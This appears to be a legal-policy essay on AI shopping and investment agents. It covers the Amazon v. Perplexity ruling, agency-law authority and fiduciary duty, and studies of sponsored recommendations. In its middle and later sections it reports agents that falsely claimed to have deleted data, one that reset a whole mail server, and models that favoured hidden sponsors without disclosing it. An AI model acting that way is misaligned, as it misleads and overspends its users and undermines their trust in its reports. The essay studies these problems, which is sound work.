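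An agent can have a reason to hide. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it, and Amazon's terms gave it no honest way to shop in a customer's account. Amazon demanded identification because it wanted to keep Comet out. The demand would be easier to defend if Amazon had wanted to supervise agents, for example by limiting how much they could buy.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent trying to detect and block Comet. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*, the order also required Perplexity to delete customer data its agent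 had collected from password-protected pages. The order never took effect, because the courts put it on hold while Perplexity appealed. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard*, see the appeal ruling as an early guide for retailers that face outside agents.

### "A tool, not a person"

The Ninth Circuit reversed Chesney's decision on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (No. 26-1444). Judge Milan Smith's opinion for a unanimous panel depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one that gained access.

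The judges also thought that Perplexity had not used the tool to enter Amazon's system, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, which did not by itself count as entering Amazon's system. Dana would be the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so the Assistant's autonomous actions were Perplexity's. This argument is serious because when Dana asks for ink, Perplexity's model may choose the seller, the quantity and every click. The panel answered partly with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. It also worried that, on Amazon's reading, Dana could be guilty of helping Perplexity break in just by using its browser.

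The court in *Power Ventures* assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it was authorized, so the case did not prevent the panel in Amazon's case from deciding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The panel therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon's objection overrode its customers' permission. The decision allows Comet back into Amazon's store without adopting the view that a user's permission is enough. An account provider can still rely on *Power Ventures* against a company that does access its computers.

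The panel limited its ruling in several other ways:

- It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims".
- It left open whether Perplexity would gain access if, on different facts, it exercised more control over the Assistant.
- It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.
- It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law, so the case was not over.

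The terms of service could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition among the claims still available to website owners. The law firm notes that LinkedIn lost a CFAA ruling against hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's site, but later won for breach of its user agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. But Amazon's terms are with its customers, and if Perplexity never accepted them, Amazon's simplest contract claim may be against Dana, whose account it could also close.

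In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman raises the same concern about users. He also points out that a software company can become legally responsible by crossing a line that is "undefined and currently invisible." If Perplexity moved Comet's browser from Dana's computer to its own servers, Dana would type the same request and get the same ink. But Perplexity's computers would then be the ones connecting to Amazon's, and the legal result could be different.

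Amazon asked a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling would "occupy the field" where there is little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling stands, and Amazon can pursue its claims in the trial court.

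### Where the software runs

Amazon lost because of how Comet is designed, and most companies that hold passwords design their products differently. A platform like Pontera logs in to the custodian's website with the saver's password, so it is more like Power Ventures than Comet. If a custodian in California told such a platform to stop, the August ruling would probably not protect it.

The table compares the Ninth Circuit's two decisions with Kerr's test. It covers only whether the agent's provider breaks the anti-hacking law.

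| How the agent gets into Dana's account | Ninth Circuit | Kerr's test |
|---|---|---|
| With a token from the account provider | Authorized | Authorized |
| Through a browser on Dana's computer, after the account provider objects | Probably no access by the agent's provider | Probably authorized |
| From its provider's servers with Dana's password, when only the terms of use forbid it | Probably authorized | Authorized while acting for Dana |
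| From its provider's servers with Dana's password, after an explicit order to stop | Probably unauthorized | Probably authorized while acting for Dana |

The account provider's consent matters most in the last row. Kerr's test is better for a saver who can't leave a custodian, while *Power Ventures* is better for a custodian that has found a real security problem and needs to stop the logins at once. The Ninth Circuit's distinction between the second and fourth rows is harder to justify on either ground. An agent in Dana's browser can place the same bad order as one on a distant server, though keeping the password on her computer gives a thief one fewer place to steal it from.

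### What the user is owed once the agent is inside

These disputes concern who may enter an account, not what a company owes Dana once its agent is in. Suppose Dana asks for one $40 ink cartridge and the Assistant orders ten. Under the August ruling, Dana is the person who accessed Amazon, but that does not make her responsible for the extra $360. Amazon's consent wouldn't settle that either, because the order would still be a mistake if Amazon had agreed to let Comet in.

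Amazon did offer evidence that Comet served its users badly, including testimony that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The judges considered only whether this harmed Amazon, and found the threat to its reputation too abstract to support an injunction. A customer who had overpaid would have a more direct complaint, but no customer was a party to the case. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon also complained that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while denying liability for security breaches. Even if those terms are unfair to users, they don't show that Perplexity broke into Amazon's computers.

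In public, Perplexity compared the Assistant to an employee whom the customer has a right to hire, but in court it argued that the Assistant is "mere computer software" with no intent apart from the user's. The difference matters to users because software, unlike a human employee who shops for Dana, owes her no duty of loyalty or care. Kerr's test creates a similar difficulty for providers, because a company that defends its logins by claiming to be Dana's agent might also have to accept a legal agent's duties to her.

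Fidelity's consent would not make the fees for Pontera's service more reasonable either. Nebraska's regulators believe one platform charges advisers 0.25 to 0.30 percent of the assets a year, or $450 to $540 on Dana's $180,000. Some advisers pass this on to the client, and others charge their full advisory fee. A $540 charge would take 60 percent of the $900 a year Dana could save by replacing the expensive fund. The regulators doubt that such fees are reasonable when many plans already rebalance automatically.

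A custodian's refusal can still affect what an adviser owes the client. Michigan's regulators warn that many custodians' agreements waive the custodian's liability if the client has shared the login. An adviser who recommends a password-sharing service without explaining this may breach its fiduciary duty, even if it never makes a bad trade. The provider of an AI agent may not be a fiduciary, but its customers face the same risk. If a thief emptied Dana's account, the custodian could refuse to repay her because she had given the agent her password.

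## The view that duties follow the authority the user granted

Under the authority view, a company's duties to Dana depend on what she has authorized its software to do. She decides what the agent may do in an account, even though the account provider lets it in. If she authorizes an agent only to pay her electricity bill, the company behind it has to get that payment right, but if she authorizes it to run both accounts, the company has to look after $200,000.

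The view comes from the law on human agents, who can often do more than they are permitted to do. An assistant with an employer's credit card could use it to buy a vacation, but is allowed to buy only what the job requires. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who holds that in every fiduciary relationship the fiduciary can use its power for more purposes than it is allowed to.

The authority view bases an agent's duties on what the user permitted it to do, rather than on everything the credentials let it do. The access view uses the broader basis because a thief with the same credentials could do all of those things. The authority view gives a clear answer when Dana shares her trading account password but asks only for recommendations. The agent can trade but has no authority to, so any trade would breach its duty, even a profitable one. Tests based on discretion handle this case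 poorly.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a human agent has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. So if Dana dislikes tobacco companies but has never mentioned it, a human agent who buys a tobacco stock for her may well have acted with authority.

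Actual authority includes implied authority, because nobody spells out every step of a job. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In Riedl and Desai's example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. Implied authority can also commit people to terms they have never seen. The American Law Institute describes a case against Tamko, which printed contract terms on its packages of roofing shingles. Roofers opened the packages, and a federal appeals court held the homeowners who had hired them to those terms. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" while buying something for Dana does much the same thing as the roofers.

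Under Section 2.02, a human agent must interpret a vague instruction reasonably, in light of the context and the agent's duty of loyalty, so an action can fit the instruction's words and still exceed the agent's authority. A human who sold all of Dana's stocks because cash has the lowest fees would have exceeded their authority, since Dana also asked for a 60/40 mix and no reasonable person would think "cut fees" canceled that request.

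Agency law helps less in deciding whether the 60/40 mix applies to each account or to both together, because either reading is reasonable. Kolt notes that a human agent sometimes has to ask the principal for clarification. He suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask. But every question takes some of the time Dana hoped to save.

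Authority can also end without an order to stop. Dana might tell an AI agent to sell $1,000 of stock a week to build up cash for a house, then mention that the purchase has fallen through. Under section 3.09, a human agent's authority ends once they should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to what they are doing. The AI agent's token would still work, so the next sale would go ahead unless the agent inferred from Dana's message that it should stop.

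A broker usually can't see what Dana has told her agent, so agency law also protects people who rely on appearances. Under section 2.03, someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes they have authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. In Riedl and Desai's example, a vice president with a title and a business card may commit the company to a contract they had no permission to sign. The company bears that risk because it is responsible for managing the impression it gives.

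If the principal has said nothing about an agent, a third party may be able to rely on estoppel under section 2.05. This makes a person liable for carelessly letting a third party believe that a transaction was on that person's account, if the third party justifiably acted on the belief and suffered a loss as a result.

AI agents may also pass parts of a job to other AI agents. Under section 3.15, a human agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt explains that the agent generally needs reason to believe that the principal consents, except in an emergency when the two can't communicate. Suppose the company that supplies Dana's agent hands her bond purchases to another company's agent, which buys the wrong bond. If the same rule applied to the companies, Dana could claim from the company she dealt with,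 without working out whose software had failed.

### An agent that buys too much

Dana puts $5,000 in a separate account and tells her agent never to hold more than $2,000 of any one stock. The agent spends the whole $5,000 on one company's shares, which then fall 20 percent. Dana has lost $1,000, of which $400 comes from the $2,000 she allowed and $600 from the $3,000 beyond the agent's authority.

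If the law treats the agent's provider like a human agent, whether the trade binds Dana to her broker depends on what the broker could see. If she typed the limit only into the agent's chat window and approved a token that allows unlimited trading in the account, the broker has good reason to think she authorized the order. Dana has created apparent authority and must pay for all the shares. But if she set the limit through the broker, so that the token includes it, the broker could not reasonably believe that she had authorized a $5,000 order. She would have a strong argument that she owes at most the $2,000 within her limit.

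A shared password complicates this, because apparent authority requires the broker to believe that someone is authorized to act for Dana, and a broker that sees only her login doesn't know anyone else is involved. It would have to rely on estoppel instead, arguing that Dana was careless to give away her password and let the broker think the order was hers. She would probably be bound, especially if the account's terms made her responsible for orders placed with her login.

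Even if the trade did not bind Dana at first, she could adopt it afterwards. The American Law Institute quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had been authorized. Suppose the broker overlooked the limit in the token, and Dana found out that evening but kept the shares. In *Ratification*, DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a court may infer consent when a principal accepts and keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act.

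But Dana must first know all the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Dana would not have that knowledge if she never opened the notification on her phone, or if it showed that the agent had bought some shares but not how many.

Dana also can't wait indefinitely to see how the shares do. Otherwise she could keep a $1,000 gain if they rose 20 percent and leave the broker with a $1,000 loss if they fell 20 percent. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option that only the principal holds, and explains that the law has to limit it out of fairness to the third party. Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter from an old legal treatise, adds that a principal can't ratify only the attractive part of an act. If the $5,000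 order was a single unauthorized act, Dana couldn't keep $2,000 of the shares and return the rest.

Ratification is hard to apply to software, because a principal can ratify only the act of an agent or of someone claiming to be one. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a marketing firm sent an unlawful text message and the recipient sued five other companies for ratifying it. The court ruled that the companies could not have ratified the message, because the marketing firm was not their agent and did not claim to be. If Dana's AI agent is only a tool, she might have nothing to ratify unless the provider was acting for her.

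The remaining question is what a human agent would owe Dana. If the overspending courier customer in Riedl and Desai's example owes the $50 above the limit, a human who bought $5,000 of the stock would owe Dana $600. An honest mistake would be no defense, since DeMott notes that a human agent who exceeds their authority "even unwittingly" breaches their duty. But the amount could change with the facts:

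- If the shares had risen 20 percent, Dana would keep the whole $1,000 gain, because the benefits of an agent's work belong to the principal.
- If the extra $3,000 would otherwise have gone into a stock that fell 10 percent, the agent could argue that Dana would have lost $300 of it anyway and is owed only the other $300.
- If Dana found out when the shares were down 5 percent and kept them, the agent could argue that it owes only $150, because she chose to risk the later losses.
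- If Dana ratified the purchase, she might give up her claim against the agent entirely. DeMott considers that unfair to a principal who ratifies only to avoid a greater loss, and notes that the law tends to soften the result.

Dana could also claim the full $1,000 by arguing that the whole order was unauthorized, since the agent never placed an order for $2,000. The answer might depend on whether she would have been happy to own $2,000 of that stock.

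On the tool view, Dana bears the $1,000 herself. On the authority view, she can recover about $600, but only if some company counts as her legal agent or the law holds it to an agent's standard.

### Duties that stay the same and duties that grow

The Restatement sets out a legal agent's duties in sections 8.01 to 8.12. Some of these duties apply in full no matter how small the job is. For example, a human agent authorized only to pay for Dana's $30 subscription still can't take a secret $2 commission from the seller. Other duties require more work as the agent's authority grows.

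| Duty | Section | Effect of wider authority |
|---|---|---|
| Act loyally, without secret payments, self-dealing or competing with the principal | 8.01 to 8.04 | None |
| Do not misuse the principal's property or confidential information | 8.05 | Same duty, but usually more to protect |
| Keep the promises in any contract with the principal | 8.07 | Depends on the contract |
| Act with normal care, competence and diligence | 8.08 | Grows with the difficulty of the job |
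| Stay within authority and follow lawful instructions | 8.09 | None |
| Behave reasonably and avoid damaging the principal's enterprise | 8.10 | None |
| Pass on facts the principal would want to know | 8.11 | Grows as more facts become relevant |
| Keep property separate, keep records and account for transactions | 8.12 | Grows with the property and transactions involved |

The duty of care can become more demanding when the user grants more authority. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that Section 8.08 compares a human agent with others "in similar circumstances". Someone who pays Dana's roofer has to check the name and the amount, while someone who manages her retirement plan should also understand diversification and tax, and be able to tell a cheap fund from an expensive one. An agent that claims special expertise has to act with that expertise,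 so a provider that advertised its software as a skilled portfolio manager would face a higher standard.

The duty to inform also grows with the authority granted. If Dana authorizes an agent only to renew a $30 subscription, it should tell her when the price goes up. If the agent manages her retirement plan, it should also tell her when a fund raises its fee or when the agent has broken one of her limits.

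Dana can grant wide authority in one sentence, but she can't waive the agent's duty of loyalty as easily. Section 8.06 of the Restatement allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but the agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the relationship. For example, Dana could agree that a human agent may earn a disclosed 0.1 percent commission on one bond fund, but a general statement that the agent may put its own interests first would not be enough.

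### Statutes that grade authority

Legislatures have already written graded rules for people who manage someone else's affairs. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many states have adopted, separates ordinary powers from especially dangerous ones. Under section 201, general authority over someone's finances does not allow the person holding a power of attorney to make gifts, create or change a trust, change who will inherit an account, or delegate the authority to someone else. The document must expressly grant each of these powers.

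A password usually doesn't limit its holder to the tasks the user requested. A company that stores the password to Dana's retirement plan may be able to change who will receive the $180,000 when she dies, even if she has asked it only to rebalance her investments. A general power of attorney would not give a person the authority to make that change.

The Act doesn't require an express grant for every risky power. An agent with general authority over Dana's retirement plans can withdraw money from them, because the money still belongs to her. The powers that do need an express grant are mostly those that could give her property away or change who receives it after her death. A rule for AI agents would probably have to add withdrawals to that list, because a hijacked agent could quickly empty an account.

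Section 114 imposes several duties that the document can't change. The holder must act in good faith and stay within the authority granted. They must also do what Dana reasonably expects, if they know what that is, and otherwise act in her best interest. The Act also requires loyalty, care and record-keeping, but the document can change those duties. Section 115 lets the document excuse the holder from some liability, but not for dishonesty or reckless indifference to Dana's interests.

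Requiring an express grant protects people only if they notice what they are granting. The powers of attorney in the Munakata case expressly allowed unlimited gifts. A user who clicks through an agent's permission page may read even less than someone signing a power of attorney.

The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a 2015 model law that most states have adopted, covers executors, trustees, court-appointed guardians of property and people with powers of attorney who handle someone's online accounts. Section 15 applies the duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to them when they manage digital assets.

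Section 15 also bars fiduciaries from using their authority to impersonate the user, and it makes them authorized users under computer-access laws while they act within the scope of their duties. Both rules address problems that arise when AI agents log in as their users. The second resembles Kerr's test, though a state law can't determine how federal courts read the federal statute. The account's terms of service generally still apply, so the provider keeps much of its control.

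Access under the Act depends on what the user has granted. Under section 9, someone with a power of attorney needs express authority to see the content of the user's emails and other messages. Under section 10, general authority is enough for most other digital assets, including a record of whom the user wrote to and when. The same distinction would suit AI agents. An agent that schedules Dana's meetings may need to know who wrote to her, but not everything they said.

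Neither Act applies automatically to an AI agent. Dana's provider would have to be her fiduciary in one of the recognized ways, such as by accepting a power of attorney. Having a token or her shared password doesn't make it one. The digital-assets law covers electronic records but not the assets they represent, so it governs access to Dana's online brokerage statements but not her shares.

The EU is developing a technical way to show the limits of someone's authority. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, describes the European digital identity wallet, an app that can hold official statements about its owner. One such statement could certify that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and a shop could check it before accepting an order. Under most European civil law, as in the US, an act beyond an agent's authority generally does not bind the principal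 unless the agent had apparent authority. A shop that had checked the wallet and still accepted a €500 order would have trouble claiming that the agent appeared to have that authority.

### Whether agency law fits software

Scholars who accept that software can't be a legal agent still disagree about how useful agency law is. Kolt finds it most useful for identifying problems. One is that a user often can't tell beforehand whether an agent is good at a task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. Section 8.11 deals with this by requiring human agents to share what they know, but researchers have not settled what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. Another is that the user's instructions are bound to be incomplete, which gives the agent discretion. Kolt adds that the evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own is limited but growing. But companies build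 them for profit, so an agent may serve someone other than its user.

Kolt is more doubtful about the usual solutions. A bonus or a fine works on people because they care about money, and software generally doesn't. Programming it to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Monitoring is difficult when an agent works faster than a person can follow, although other AI systems could help. He also thinks AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, while the law's incentives mainly target disloyalty. The $5,000 stock purchase could be an example of incompetence if the agent lost track of Dana's limit and had nothing to gain from the trade.

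Riedl and Desai see a closer match between law and computer science. In both fields, nobody can list everything an agent should and shouldn't do. The law fills the gaps with implied authority, and developers fill them by training models to follow human values, which computer scientists call alignment. But developers usually think about only the user and the model, while agency law also protects the third party the agent deals with. For example, a restaurant may welcome a booking from a regular customer's agent but not from a bot that resells tables. The restaurant can't tell them apart unless the agent discloses whom it represents.

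In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification, a list of harms that engineers should prevent, and argue against applying it directly to AI agents. A human agent who exceeds a $2,000 limit faces a lawsuit afterwards, but a broker's software can reject the order before anyone loses money. They consider technical controls like this arguably stronger than legal discipline for people. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal, and to have agents explain themselves after a mistake and before acting, so that users can step in.

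When software can check a limit, having the broker enforce it is better than a lawsuit. If the broker had enforced Dana's limit, she would have lost at most $400 on that stock. But a broker's software can't check whether the agent interpreted "cut fees" sensibly.

Cheong and colleagues think the comparison with human agents is misleading. They point out that the user and the companies that train the model, host it and build the product all shape what an AI agent does, so it is hard to say who is whose agent. They also argue that AI agents fail at loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In a 2026 study they cite, by Shapira and others, an AI agent said it had deleted certain names when it had removed them only from a saved file and still had access to them in its current session. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.

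*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes much the same case, warns that the word "agent" can give users false confidence. According to the paper, people may assume that software with no interests of its own must be more loyal than a human, even though the software also follows instructions from companies that the user never sees.

Some of the studies that Cheong and colleagues cite tested models from 2023 to 2025, so today's failure rates may be quite different. But better models wouldn't fully answer their objection that agency law relies on deterrence, since an AI agent has nothing of its own to lose.

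### The provider can consent and pay

One reply is that the provider, unlike the software, is a legal person that can make agreements and lose money. It can agree to act for Dana by offering to trade for her, accepting her fee and taking her credentials, though its terms may deny that it has done so. If a fault caused an agent to exceed its limits for 1 percent of a provider's 10,000 customers, at a cost of $600 each, the provider would owe $60,000. That liability would give it good reason to add a check that rejects orders above a customer's limit. Kolt also cites scholars who argue that companies producing AI may be very sensitive to damage to their reputations.

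Provider liability also suits failures of competence, because the threat of a fine can lead a company to test its model longer or withdraw a feature that doesn't work, even though it can't make the model try harder.

*Agents Aren't Agents* comes close to accepting this reply. It rejects the idea that the software could be a subagent of the provider, because a subagent has to be personally liable and put the user's interests ahead of the provider's. The paper concludes that "the only plausible option" within agency law is to treat the provider as the legal agent and make it fully responsible for what the software does.

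Cheong and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Some scholars would hold providers liable as employers are for their employees, but an employer is usually responsible only for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and courts may ask whether an employee was acting for personal reasons. That question makes little sense for software. It doesn't arise, however, if the provider is itself Dana's legal agent, because the provider would then be responsible for its own failure to stay within her limit, just as a human broker would be after relying on a faulty program.

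Control is a harder problem because a legal agent acts under the principal's control, but Dana can't see or change the hidden instructions that the provider gives the model. Defenders of this view can reply that a principal's control is never complete. Kolt quotes an official comment on the Restatement that "no agent is an automaton". Dana can still set limits and revoke access, which may be about as much control as many people have over a human investment manager. She has less protection if a developer changes the underlying model overnight and neither she nor the company that sold her the agent knows.

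Even if a company owes Dana a duty, she may be unable to prove that it broke that duty, because the provider has the logs and the fault may lie with a model that another company trained. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, so that Dana wouldn't have to prove fault, or rules that shift the burden of proof to the company that controls the evidence. Under such a rule, Dana might only have to show her instruction and the $5,000 purchase, and the provider would have to pay the $600 unless it could show that she had changed the limit.

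Agency law offers Dana less when the software has no authority to act for her. In an example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, someone who uses ChatGPT to look for cheap flights has no agency relationship with it because the software does nothing that affects a third party. Likewise, if an agent recommends a costly fund and Dana buys it herself, the agent has not exceeded any authority, even if the fund company paid the agent's provider for the recommendation.

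## The view that loyalty is owed from the first recommendation

Suppose Dana's agent can only read her accounts. A fund company pays the agent's provider $180 a year for each customer who puts $180,000 into its fund, which costs that customer $900 a year more than a nearly identical one. The agent recommends the expensive fund, and Dana buys it herself. She bears the same extra cost as if the agent had placed the order. On the loyalty view, the provider wronged her when its agent made the recommendation, so a duty that begins with trading would begin too late.

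The payment creates the conflict of interest, not the agent's access. If the agent could also trade, Dana would lose her chance to refuse, but the provider would have the same reason to favor the fund. Product-safety rules would not address this conflict because, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, a product can work exactly as intended and still sacrifice the user's interest to profit.

Investment advisers owe their clients loyalty even when they only make recommendations. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021) similarly proposes that where users need loyalty from an AI system, developers should design it mainly to benefit those users, or at least tell them about unavoidable conflicts of interest.

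### What the provider undertakes

Only some chatbot answers create a relationship of trust, so supporters of this view need a way to tell which ones do. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) looks at what the system undertook in practice to do for the user. A court would consider how the company markets and designs the system, how it presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it.

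Marks starts from a failed proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who suggested more than a decade ago treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" toward their users. Marks thinks the idea never took hold in law because people don't delegate a defined job to a platform or depend on its judgment in the way fiduciary law requires. But companies invite that kind of trust when they sell AI systems as advisers, therapists or agents.

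If Dana's provider advertises a personal portfolio adviser, and the agent tells her each week what to buy, the provider has undertaken to advise her on investments. Marks would have it owe her three duties within that job:

- Loyalty, which rules out kickbacks, self-dealing and exploiting her emotional reliance on the system.
- Care, meaning competence that matches what the system was built to do and can do.
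- Confidentiality, which protects what she shares from sale or disclosure without her authorization.

The provider would not take on every obligation of a human financial adviser, and it would not owe Dana a doctor's duties. It might owe her nothing if she treated a general chatbot as her financial adviser without encouragement from the marketing or the chatbot. But what the system tells her can create a duty, so a company that sells "general information" could still become a fiduciary if its agent keeps assuring Dana that it is looking after her retirement.

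Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also bases the duty on an undertaking. The developer must not only have power over the user's welfare but also have undertaken to act in the user's interest, which Lange says it can do through the system's design. The user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. Power alone isn't enough, because employers have power over their employees' welfare without being fiduciaries. The undertaking is stronger if the system is built for sensitive advice, invites users to share a lot about themselves, and is meant for continued use. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with personal instructions and stored context, normally meets all three conditions.

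On Lange's account, the first recommendation may be slightly too early for loyalty to be owed. Someone who asks one question and leaves has relied on the developer very little. Dana has relied on it more, even on the first day, because she has connected her accounts to get advice about them.

### Disclosing a conflict, banning it or serving the user

The duty of loyalty could mean at least three rules. A disclosure rule would make the provider tell Dana about the $180, after which she could still buy the fund. A ban on conflicts would make the provider refuse the money, but its agent might still recommend the expensive fund out of carelessness. A positive duty to serve Dana's interest would require the provider to have its agent look for a suitable fund, considering fees and tax, even if nobody had offered to pay the provider.

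The two main design proposals from 2026 combine these rules. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies should treat the conversational agents they design to behave like human advisers as "digital fiduciaries". The agent would have to act in good faith in the user's best interest, though an honest mistake would not be a breach. The company would have to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or have the agent decline to answer. For example, if payday lenders had funded the company, its agent would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. The company would also have to protect users' information and could not sell it in ways that harm them.

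Erickson's proposal covers advice, whether or not the agent can act on it. The Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues is narrower. It would make developers and deployers fiduciaries only when an agent under their control acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the scope of that authority. They would have to:

- Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
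- Keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as financial services.

The second rule does not ban every conflict. If two funds were equally good and cost the same, the provider could disclose the $180 and have its agent recommend the fund that pays it. But it could not steer Dana into paying an extra $900. A chatbot that recommends the fund from general knowledge would fall outside the framework, while an agent that reads Dana's accounts with her token might fall within it because she has delegated that access.

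The proposals also differ on who should create the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create it, because they think courts are unlikely to find an agency relationship when users don't directly control what the agent does. Marks thinks courts can begin now, since judges have long recognized new fiduciary relationships by examining the facts. Marks's approach avoids the problem of control because it doesn't require the provider to be Dana's legal agent, but it would leave providers unsure of their legal position until courts had decided several cases.

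Legislators have made little progress toward a duty of loyalty. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, is still a discussion draft. It would have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a "Duty of Loyalty" bill that North Carolina legislators introduced in 2025.

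### Experiments with sponsored flights and books

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily 23 AI models would favor a sponsor when playing a flight-booking assistant. Hidden instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favor certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost a little over half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

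Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time on average.

Riedl and Desai had warned about companies secretly giving their agents instructions that conflict with the user's, which they consider a violation of the duty of loyalty. The experiment measured how models respond to such instructions but not how many companies write them, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

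*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on 12 models, most of them new to the experiment, and found that customers could protect themselves with one sentence. When the customer asked the assistant to list the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations from ten open-weight models fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent. With GPT-4o, the customer's sentence reduced the rate from 45 percent to zero, while an instruction from the company to serve only the customer reduced it to 26 percent.

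That result weakens the case for a legal duty, since teaching people to ask for a table is easy. But they have to know to ask, and asking may not help those in the most trouble. Two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials in which the user described financial distress. Maier and colleagues doubt that someone in that position would stop to compare offers.

The clearest evidence about disclosure comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an experiment in which 2,012 US e-book readers each chose a book from a catalog. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted.

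| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

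The accuracy figures count participants who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. The paper's suggested explanation is that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. A provider could therefore tell Dana about the $180 and still talk her into the expensive fund, which is a reason to limit conflicts as well as disclose them.

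The study is weaker evidence of harm. The books cost $10 or less, and participants who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking $1. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Any harm to participants is also harder to measure than Dana's $900 loss. Lange would reply that a fiduciary can breach its duty without causing harm.

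Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that Walmart's chief executive told investors shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35 percent more than those who did not. Sparky may not have caused the extra spending, because people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

### Whether people follow the advice

The loyalty view is more urgent if people usually do what an AI system recommends. Two experiments with money at stake suggest that they often don't. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a study of 600 people, some of whom decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

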